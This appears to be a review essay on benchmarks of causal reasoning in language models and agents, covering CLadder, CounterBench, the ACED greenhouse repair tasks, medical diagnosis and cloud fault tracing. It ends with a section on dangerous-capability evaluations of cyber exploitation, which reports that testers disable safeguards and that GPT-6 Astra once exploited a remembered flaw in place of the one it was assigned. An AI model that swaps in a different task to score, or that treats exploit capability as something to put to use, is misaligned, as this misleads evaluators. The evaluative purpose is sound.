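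A model's good guess on an incomplete question doesn't show that it would also guess on a complete one. Clarke and colleagues found that the story alone often reveals the direction of an effect. For example, a sensible person forced to answer yes or no to a question about smoking and cancer would do better than chance even without the numbers.

In another experiment, researchers removed one token at a time from questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model always answered one question correctly in its original wording, but was almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any of several unimportant words raised this to almost 100%. This is strong evidence of erratic behaviour, but the model was apparently answering without written reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of questions of this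 type right without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so few such questions can have an 8% success rate when the model reasons.

The scores for each type of question give a better test of the shortcut explanation. If the leading models used the same patterns as the classifier, they should do best on the same types of question.

| Type of question | Classifier | GPT-5.5, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5, written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, written reasoning |
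|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliders | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The models' accuracy doesn't match how well shortcuts work on each type of question. Collider questions have the simplest shortcut, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of them wrong. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the classifier did no better than guessing, while both models were right more than 93% of the time. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the candle has wax. Would the room be dark if nobody had blown the candle out?

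Written reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's score on these counterfactuals by 24 points. We would expect this if the model was working through the rules, because recognising a familiar phrase should not require written reasoning. A subtler pattern that the classifier missed could still explain some of the success, and the models' training data may well have included CLadder. But the table does not support the view that the leading models' scores come mostly from the shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues identified.

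Earlier models seemed to depend more on familiar questions. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) altered CLadder questions by adding a counterfactual assumption that changed something already stated. The best GPT, Llama and Phi models they tested became about 20% less accurate, while irrelevant additions reduced accuracy less. The altered questions require an extra step, which could make them harder for anyone. However, when the team made similar changes to school mathematics problems, altered problems with three steps were harder for the models than original ones with seven. Most models improved when the prompt included solved examples of both original and altered problems, so part of the difficulty was probably the unfamiliar format.

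### CounterBench and one-word answers

If a model can reason about causes, it should also do well on a test that somebody else has built. Clarke and colleagues therefore tried CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names and between five and nine events each. One of the questions has these rules:

- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- The absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim.
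- Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox.

The answer to "Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee?" is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

The commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tested answered between 48.6% and 52.2% of CounterBench questions correctly. Half the correct answers are yes, so these scores are no better than chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems.

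The appendix to their paper weakens this conclusion because it shows that they used a "one-word prompt". Most of the models had no written reasoning, so they had to work through up to nine events before producing their first token. Chen and colleagues had already found that this format understates what models can do. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 52.8% when given only the questions, 75.8% when also told to identify the causal links and work step by step, and 89.4% when given a more detailed procedure and solved examples. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 51.9% to 91.8% in the same way. The detailed procedure tells the model how to solve the problem, so these results show that such models can answer the questions when given a method, but not that they would find one themselves.

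The step-by-step replies also show where models go wrong. In one attempt at the Nuv question, the model correctly worked out that Druk would be absent, then wrote that Plog would be absent too because it had dropped the "not" in the rule. Chen and colleagues attributed 86% of the errors they examined to mistakes like this in applying the rules, rather than to misreading the links. They also had models pass the problem to causal-inference software, with little success. GPT-4o scored 51.4%. However, they had to rebuild the software from a published description, so the low score may reflect problems with their version more than the limits of tool use in general.

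It is still unclear why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% on CounterBench with written reasoning switched on. The one-word instruction limits the reply but need not prevent a model from reasoning first. Both models got more than 93% of CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules right, so it would be strange if they were much worse than GPT-4o at CounterBench. They may have reasoned very little because they had to reply with only one word. They may also have given the same answer to nearly every question, which scores about 50% on a balanced test and which Chen and colleagues saw several older models do. A mistake in how the researchers matched replies to correct answers would produce similar scores. Clarke and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Someone needs to repeat the test and let the models write out their answers.

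The strangest result is the simple classifier's score of 79.1% on CounterBench, far higher than any language model's. Clarke and colleagues describe this as a transfer of what it learned from CLadder. But the classifier got only 48.6% right on CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules, the questions most like CounterBench. It is hard to see how it could have learned to answer such questions from CLadder.

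CounterBench probably has shortcuts of its own. If every rule has one thing, or several together, causing the next, then removing the first cause always prevents the last effect, so the answer is no. A yes requires a rule with an "or" or a "not", like the ones about Zimb and Plog. The classifier checks whether a question contains "or", which would help if it had learned to associate the word with yes answers. Whatever the explanation, the 79.1% shows that the wording of CounterBench questions partly predicts their answers. It isn't evidence that the classifier reasons about causes or that language models can't.

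Another comparison in the same paper is evidence against the idea that leading models learned CLadder's patterns from leaked copies. Clarke and colleagues trained the four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions, and the models' CounterBench scores rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. If the leading models had learned the same patterns from leaked copies, they should have shown some of this improvement on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues infer that the leading models rely on something different.

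### Replacing familiar words with symbols

Yu and Zhou looked for another kind of shortcut, in which a model answers from associations learned in training, such as the one between smoking and cancer, instead of the figures in the question. Their method, Caliper, replaces the names of variables with symbols, so that "smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A system that reasons only from the stated links and figures should give the same answer to both versions.

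They tested fourteen models, all with publicly downloadable parameters except Qwen3-Max. When symbols replaced familiar words in CLadder's questions about interventions, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for the five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for the nine large ones. The small models lost the most on topics where people have strong expectations, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points), but did slightly better with symbols on some other topics, including water. This is good evidence that familiar words influenced their answers.

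It is less clear how much this result shows about causal reasoning, since the models were not far above chance to begin with. Yu and Zhou also replaced the made-up words in other CLadder questions with symbols, and found that this made no difference. They take this as confirmation that familiar words are what matters. But the models were already close to chance on those questions, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen.

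The replacement also damaged some questions. In Yu and Zhou's printed version of the freckles question, "freckles" becomes X₃, but the final question is about X₂, which had replaced "treatment". In another, the figures compare people who drink coffee with people who don't, but the question is whether "X₂ coffee" will make an alarm more likely to ring, so a reader has to guess that X₂ means drinking. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the awkward grammar and argue that it cannot explain the overall pattern, because the losses depend so much on the topic. That argument is reasonable, but the wording may have caused some of the wrong answers in their examples.

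Caliper's results are even harder to interpret on CRASS and e-CARE, two multiple-choice tests of everyday causal knowledge. When the paper replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X₁, the large models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. We expect a vase dropped on concrete to break because we know what vases and concrete are like, but we can't tell what happens when X₁ is dropped on X₂. The replacement removed information that the answers depend on, so the lower accuracy is not a sign of a reasoning failure.

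Yu and Zhou also tested mainly direct answers, and they instructed the large models to output nothing else. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou tried a step-by-step prompt on the small models, but nearly half the replies contained neither a yes nor a no. They had limited these replies to 256 tokens, which may have cut many off before the answer. Solved examples worked better for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the small models. With five in its prompt, it got 72.2% of the questions with symbols right, compared with 64.0% of the original questions when it had no examples.

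Leading models that can reason in writing do not seem to have this weakness. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on several public versions of CLadder, including one with made-up words and one with causal links that contradict common sense. It got 94.1% right on the first and 95.2% on the second, about the same as its 94.7% on their own questions. GPT-5.5 may have seen some of the questions in training, which makes these figures less certain, but a model that relied mostly on its knowledge of the world should have done much worse on the version that contradicts common sense.

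### Choosing a statistical analysis

The questions in CLadder and CounterBench specify which causal links exist. A researcher who wants to know whether a treatment works usually has data and some background knowledge, and has to decide what to measure, what to adjust for and which assumptions are reasonable. A model could answer every CLadder question correctly and still make these decisions badly.

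*CausalPitfalls*, a benchmark by Du and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, covers some of the ways such analyses go wrong. One is survivorship bias, where the data include only cases that passed some selection. For example, a study of successful companies might find that most of them took large risks, without counting the companies that took the same risks and failed. Another is mistakenly adjusting for a collider. Clarke and colleagues, who cite this work as a complement to their own, report that models' conclusions changed with the names of the variables. This resembles Yu and Zhou's finding, but in problems closer to real research.

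*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) separates the choice of a general strategy from the details. A leading model chose the right strategy in 84% of cases but specified the whole analysis correctly in only 30%. If a fully correct analysis requires the right strategy, the model got some detail wrong in nearly two thirds of the cases where its strategy was right.

A mistake in the details can spoil a sound strategy. In the kidney-stone example, adjusting for bleeding instead of stone size would give a misleading answer, though the calculation would still run and produce a plausible percentage. Ran and colleagues found a similar pattern in environmental science, where leading models' remaining mistakes were mostly in choosing the right method for the case.

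A system with a 30% success rate on complete specifications could still be useful, since an expert could correct a nearly right analysis, and some errors change the result very little. That rate would be a serious problem if people acted on the analyses without checking them.

### How people do on the same questions

Chen and colleagues asked two doctoral students who were experts in causal inference to answer 200 CounterBench questions. The students averaged 97.75%, or four to five mistakes each, and took four hours, which is 72 seconds per question. They had guidelines and practice examples, and had discussed beforehand how to interpret the questions. The best language model result in the study was 91.8%, also with instructions and examples. Under these roughly comparable conditions, the experts made about a quarter as many mistakes as a model from 2024.

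*CausalEval* (2024), a survey of causal reasoning in language models, used a similar approach for benchmarks without published human scores. It trained three graduate students in causal reasoning, then had them answer 100 questions from each benchmark. Such comparisons show what people can do with preparation and time. They are a poor guide to how most people would do, and a worse one to how anyone would do on the Nuv question if they had to answer immediately.

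People and models may also differ in what they respond to. *CausalEval* describes an experiment with short stories in which one event depends on an earlier one, as taking a cake out of the oven depends on putting it in. Larger models were better than smaller ones at reacting when a story said the earlier event had not happened. When the story left that event out, none of the models behaved like human readers.

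Neither Clarke and colleagues nor Yu and Zhou tested people. Clarke and colleagues relied on their own judgement when they called a deleted word unimportant to a human, or two questions equally difficult. They are probably right about "hard-working", but it is less obvious how many people would stay above chance on CLadder after a program had replaced the names with symbols, or how many would reject a conclusion for sounding absurd even though it fits the figures. Without results from people, we cannot tell how much of the models' sensitivity to wording is specific to machines.

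### What a high or a low score can establish

A high score shows that a system can answer the kind of questions in the test, but it is weak evidence of causal reasoning if other methods could produce the same score. GPT-5.5's 99.6% on the average effects of treatments is weak evidence because a classifier with no information about the causal links gets 96.8%. Its 94.0% on counterfactuals with fixed rules is much stronger evidence because the same classifier scores at chance on them. Clarke and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the benchmark's public data, and suggest keeping the program that generates the questions secret.

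A low score shows that a system failed under particular conditions, and the conditions can matter more than the questions. One old model in Chen and colleagues' study, Babbage-002, scored 9.8% with step-by-step instructions, far below chance, because most of its replies were blank, repetitive or otherwise unusable. Marking can have a similar effect. He, Huang and colleagues looked at the formulas that four small models wrote for CLadder questions. When a formula had to match the official one exactly, Mistral-7B was right 58% of the time. When any formula that follows from the official one by the rules of causal inference counted, it was right 94% of the time. For example, if stone size is the only confounder, the success rate of open surgery among patients with large stones is the same whether we write it with do(x) or without. (The models also supplied the causal graphs for this check, so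 a wrong graph could have let a wrong formula through.)

A model that fails when prompted for a one-word answer but succeeds when it can write out its reasoning has the ability, but can't use it without writing out the steps. So the scores of around 50% on CounterBench matter for a system that has to answer immediately, but matter little for an AI agent that can write as many steps as it needs.

Based on the written tests, leading models can probably solve small causal problems when the question supplies the links and figures and they have enough room to work through them. There is much less evidence that they can decide for themselves which links to assume, and the 30% result on complete analyses suggests that they often can't. But that result comes from a written test, where a model can't check an assumption by changing something and seeing what happens.

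## Tests in which AI agents must experiment to find a cause

A written causal question names a cause and an effect and asks how they are related. Someone whose greenhouse has started to produce less knows only the effect. To find the cause, they have to choose experiments, run them, interpret results that other influences may have distorted, and decide when they know enough to act. An agent could be good at answering written questions and bad at this, because there are usually far more possible experiments than anyone can run. Changing each of 25 controls by itself, once up and once down, would take 50 experiments.

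*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests two abilities separately. In one part, the agent receives a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another. It has four turns in which to request observations or set a variable and see the result. Nine of the 17 models got at least 96% of these questions right with at least one of the agent designs tested. Guessing would get about half right. In the other part, the agent has to repair a failing system without being told what to ask. The best model succeeded in 43% of cases.

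### Repairing a simulated greenhouse

Each repair task simulates a system, such as a greenhouse, hospital ward or data centre, whose output has dropped because of a hidden cause. A structural causal model that the agent never sees determines the result of every experiment. The agent starts with a report that describes when the drop began and lists about 25 controls and 26 readings, with their usual levels and ranges. Some controls act on the cause, while others only relieve the symptoms, do harm or have no effect.

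The agent can observe 400 units of the system as they currently run, or set any combination of controls to any values and observe 400 new units. It gets 15 experiments and can analyse the results in Python. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, far below the ideal of 25.6. Through several hidden steps, this disturbs the plants' supply of micronutrients and damages their leaves, which appears in the readings as leaf necrosis. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are also correlated with yield, but only because all three depend on a plant's planting group, which the agent cannot see. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls reduce the yield above a certain dose.

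An agent that relied only on correlations might recommend changing the temperature, which would not help. A successful agent might first raise irrigation to 18 pulses and see the yield go up. It might then try 25 and 32 pulses to find where the yield peaks, and recommend about 25. It would identify leaf necrosis as the sign of the hidden cause, and canopy temperature and soil moisture as misleading correlates. The ideal setting raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

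The benchmark software simulates the recommended fix and calculates its benefit,

B = (U(fix) − U(nothing)) / (U(best fix) − U(nothing)),

where U is the average true outcome. The fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If 1,040 grams is the best this greenhouse can do, a fix has to reach 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 grams. A setting that reached 980 grams would fail, although it would recover 83% of the loss.

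The explanation is scored separately, as the average of several marks, and needs 0.8 to pass. One mark is for the sign of the hidden cause, one is for the misleading correlates, and one is for the direction of each control that acts on the cause. In the greenhouse, an agent that named only one of the two correlates but got the rest right would get half the mark for correlates and pass with (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.83. If it named the wrong sign of the cause and got the rest right, it would fail with 0.67. The software accepts a repair only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

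### Where the investigations stop

On a set of 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra's repairs passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's 17%, averaged over three runs. Results on the stated questions predicted these pass rates poorly. GPT-6 Astra never got more than 94% of those questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got at least 96% right with every agent design that could collect data but repaired almost none of the systems.

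The simulator can grade every combination of settings an agent tries, so Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of systems on which a model reached each stage in its first run.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
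|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered and moved it the right way. When they failed, they had usually missed the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, by never testing an effective control alone or by testing it only in the wrong direction. Agents rarely wasted a working fix. Once they had tried one, they recommended it 95% of the time. (GPT-6.1 Sol's fourth figure is higher than its third because an agent can recommend a combination that it has not tried.)

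The kind of causal problem mattered at least as much as the model. These are the percentages of working fixes, whether or not the explanation was right, for five of the nine kinds:

| What makes the system hard to repair | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
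| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5's figures cover all 540 systems in the benchmark, while the figures for the other two models cover three runs on the smaller set. That set has only six systems of each kind, so GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

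The two hardest kinds of test both require the agent to fix two causes. Three times, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which group to treat but left out the fix for the other cause. A likely reason for such failures is that fixing one cause brings a real improvement, which can look like success. The difficulty of handling two controls can't fully explain them, since GPT-6 Astra found most of the fixes that depend on a combination. The scoring also hides partial progress. If each cause accounts for half the loss, an agent that fixes only one recovers half the output but still fails.

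### Causal mistakes, or poor search and memory

In the standard test, an agent sees only the report, the latest result and its own notes at each turn, although it can analyse earlier data with code. With the full conversation history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% (22 systems) in its first run to 56% (30 systems), and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. The pass rates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 barely changed.

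Chance could account for part of these gains. GPT-6.1 Sol passed on 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three runs under identical conditions, and the 21-point drop between the first two runs is larger than GPT-6 Astra's gain. GPT-6 Astra's repeat runs were steadier, at 48% and 39%, which makes it more plausible that the history helped.

Some failures look more like failures of causal reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 often tested an effective control without moving it in the helpful direction, perhaps because it relied on a misleading correlation. It also had trouble explaining its successes. Giving it the full history raised its rate of working fixes from 39% to 52%, but its pass rate rose only from 17% to 19%, so forgetting does not seem to be why its explanations failed. Allowing it 30 experiments raised the pass rate to 30%.

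The strongest evidence that search matters comes from a simple program. It takes one set of observations, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and looks for the best dose of the one or two that work. It found working fixes for 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for choosing controls and doses at random. The program failed on every system of the two hardest kinds and could not explain the causes well.

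The program uses correlation only to shortlist controls, then runs experiments, which reveal whether a correlation is misleading. The agents could have done the same, since they could collect the same data and write code to rank the controls. The program has some advantages, because it keeps every result and the same people designed both it and the systems. Still, its score shows that an agent could do much better than most of these models did simply by searching more systematically. It also shows that finding a working fix may take much less causal understanding than explaining why it works.

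Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues say that further controlled experiments are needed to separate causal mistakes from statistical ones or from poor search. The evidence so far suggests a mixture that differs from model to model. GPT-6 Astra seems to fail mainly by not completing a search that started well, while Claude Opus 5.5 also had trouble working out which way an effect goes.

### What scrambled knowledge removes

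In ACED, the names of the controls are realistic but their roles are random. Irrigation frequency is the cause in one greenhouse and may do nothing in the next, so an agent can't solve the task by remembering what usually goes wrong in greenhouses. Because nobody had written down the causal facts about these systems, GPT-6 Astra's results are good evidence against the view that language models can only recite causal facts that people discovered.

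The design also makes the test harder than most real repairs, because sensible expectations about irrigation don't help, and an agent that starts by following them may waste experiments. Experience wouldn't help a human grower either, but no people took the test, so we don't know how well a grower would have done with 15 experiments. The ACED team suggests that future versions include systems where knowledge of the field narrows the search without revealing the answer.

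### Good predictions from an incomplete causal model

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used artificial worlds, but asked agents for a prediction instead of a repair. The agent sees records of some crystals, can change the properties of one of them, and has to predict the resonance frequency of another. It also has to state which properties affect which. Each world has three to seven variables.

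With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its score for identifying the causal links was 0.47 out of 1. When it could combine observation and experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while its score for the links rose to 0.80.

A model can predict well without knowing all the links because it needs only one equation. Suppose

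frequency = 10 + 2 × temperature + 3 × radiation.

An agent that has found this equation can predict the frequency of any crystal whose temperature and radiation it can read, without knowing that each extra unit of radiation also raises the temperature by half a degree. But if someone turns the radiation up by one unit, the frequency rises by 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and an agent that did not know about the heating would expect a rise of 3. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent needs a causal model to handle this kind of change.

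CausaLab also gives some indication of how much the choice of experiments matters. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, predicted correctly in 48% of worlds with four variables when it chose its own experiments, and in 90% when the researchers supplied the results of well-chosen ones. Poor choices therefore caused much of its difficulty with prediction. Its score for identifying the links went down, however, so the better data did not lead it to a better causal model.

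The agents also failed partly because they stopped too soon. They used only about half of the permitted experiments in both successful and failed runs, and in failed runs they often settled on an explanation that contradicted their own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its explanation against the data once before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%. These models are older than the best ones in ACED, so Yang and colleagues' exact figures are probably out of date.

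According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), NewtonBench has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, each based on a familiar law that the benchmark's designers have altered. In one task, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. The agent has to find the altered equation by choosing experiments, so remembering the real law is not enough. But *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent already knows which variables are relevant. A good score on NewtonBench therefore would not show that an agent could find the few controls that matter among about 25, as it must in ACED.

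*EurekaBench* (October 2026) is closer to real research, with problems from fields such as plasma physics and ice-shelf flow. The strongest of seven agents proposed mechanisms whose predictions were about as accurate as those from human scientists' mechanisms, but the agents did much worse at drawing scientific insights from them. So the gap between predicting and explaining also appears in recent agents and on problems that involve real background knowledge.

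### Diagnosing patients

AI systems have done much better in medicine, where knowledge of the field is very useful. *Science* published a Microsoft study in October 2026 that used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, describes the method. A doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the case and asks for further details. A language model acting as gatekeeper reveals a finding only when asked for it. The study also counts the cost of visits and tests, so ordering everything is a poor strategy.

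Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it diagnosed 83% of difficult cases correctly, while general physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials got 22% of the difficult cases right.

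Dmytro Syzov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, notes that cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams of doctors, none of whom took part in the comparison. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, although Microsoft's way of organising them also helped. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better. The difficult cases come from a well-known journal, so some may have been in the models' training data. If hospitals had not published the emergency cases, memory is less likely to explain the whole result.

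A different system has also done well with real hospital records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included past emergency cases. In one case, it correctly suspected that lupus, an autoimmune disease, was causing a patient's symptoms. Lupus can inflame the heart, which the model could have learned from medical texts.

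That example shows why success at diagnosis is weak evidence that an agent can discover new causes. The agent has to choose informative questions and combine the answers, which is part of an investigation, but people have already worked out which diseases cause which symptoms and what each test result means. The agent also does not need to intervene, since a blood test gives information about the patient without changing the disease. In ACED, an agent has to change the system and find a treatment that works.

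### Tracing faults in cloud systems

AI agents have done much worse at finding faults in large computer systems, even though language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 335 recorded failures in telecom, banking and online-market systems. For each failure, the agent had to identify which component was faulty, when the fault began and why. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all three right in 12.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3.9%.

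A fault in one component can cause symptoms in many others. If a database runs out of memory, for instance, a website that depends on it may slow down, and an agent that notices the website first may blame the website. Agents mistook a symptom for the cause in about 40% of runs. They misread data in 71% and left relevant measurements unexamined in 64%, and many runs had more than one of these problems. When one model was told about the common mistakes in advance, it acknowledged the warnings and then made the same mistakes.

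Kim and colleagues blame the failures on the agent design that all five models shared, in which one agent plans the investigation and another writes the code. The models' similar failure rates do not establish this, because the models could also share a weakness. When the researchers improved communication between the two agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complete diagnoses rose only from one to three out of 41 cases. The change clearly helped with miscommunication, but most of the diagnoses were still wrong.

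The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but other work in 2026 found similar habits. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent on the same benchmark often skipped files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), some agents failed to change their hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. For example, an agent might confirm that a service's connections were normal but not go on to check how the gateway was routing traffic.

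An engineer can restart a component and see whether the problem disappears, but these agents had only recordings and could not experiment. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on a live system.

### Why familiar fields are easier

Knowledge of a field can reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. If a grower can rule out all but five of 25 controls, testing each in both directions takes 10 experiments instead of 50, and the agents in ACED had 15. An agent can also use this knowledge to judge which direction is likely to help, what dose is sensible, and whether a reading is more likely to be a cause or a symptom. ACED withholds such knowledge. Its agents often tested the wrong control, or moved it the wrong way or by the wrong amount, so the knowledge might have helped them, but ACED did not test this.

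The cloud failures show that general familiarity with a field may not be enough. A model may know what a memory leak is without knowing how one bank's components depend on one another, and that information was mostly missing. Medical cases differ because human bodies are much more alike than companies' computer systems, so what doctors learned from earlier patients usually applies to the next. The volume of data also matters, since the cloud recordings run to more than 523 million lines, while the medical gatekeeper answers one question at a time.

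A low score on an artificial world is therefore weak evidence that an agent will fail where good documentation exists. Similarly, an agent that scores well in medicine has given only weak evidence that it could find the cause of something nobody has seen before. Current agents seem most limited when they can run only a few experiments on an unfamiliar system with several causes acting at once. When experiments are easy to run, even a program that tries one control after another can make a lot of progress.

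## Tests of the ability to do serious harm

AI developers and outside researchers test whether a capable model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Trial and error is faster with software, which a person can run a thousand times in an afternoon to see what makes it fail, while an experiment on living cells can take days.

In the simplest tests, researchers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network or explaining why a laboratory procedure failed, and grade the result. They often turn off the safeguards that make the public version refuse, to find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed at a task. A model can do very well on its own and still provide no uplift, because its users may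 ask the wrong questions, overlook errors in its answers, or lack the skill to follow correct advice. Autonomy tests measure how much work an agent can finish without human direction.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

To attack a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owners don't want. In April 2026 Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a leap in both skills, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

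Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found good support for half of that claim. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Comparisons that showed little difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often relied on scores near the maximum or results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

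The evidence on finding software flaws is harder to interpret. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools.

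Elsewhere, it seems to have raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Epoch AI attributes this partly to its skill at exploits, because a model that finds a possible flaw can test it by trying to exploit it. In Pearl's terms, it can intervene instead of relying on how the code looks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement. The model was the first to complete the whole attack on one of the networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Tom Quinn, of the news site DIGIT, reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

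### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive the company's Critical rating for computer security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

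The table compares the model with its predecessor. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests.

| What the agent had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit known flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Do the same with flaws published in June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Exploit known flaws in a wider range of software (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
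| Work out what a program does without its source code (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Complete a long attack scenario (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

The perfect score in the first row partly reflects memory. In one case, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited, from memory, a different published flaw in the same software. The second row is better evidence because those flaws became public after the model's training data ended. The rise there from 5.5% to 39.0% is large, but the model still failed most of the time.

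OpenAI's experts also asked the model to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They monitored the model for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. The model had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. Attacking the operating system took 12 hours.

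Irregular's results are less alarming. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the product names and configurations from its own tests, but this means outsiders can't tell how the targets compare. The rating is also OpenAI's judgement of its own model, although a company has little obvious motive to overstate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards.

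OpenAI ran its expert-led tests in a lab, so they couldn't measure how well the model would do against an organisation whose staff notice an intrusion and respond. In Irregular's set of shorter tasks, the model succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and simulating network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion.

### What the computer does for the attacker

Building an exploit can require exact numbers, such as a memory address. An AI agent can read these numbers from a debugger and calculate with them in a short program, so weakness at arithmetic without tools should not be an obstacle. This is an inference, because the published results don't compare agents with and without these tools.

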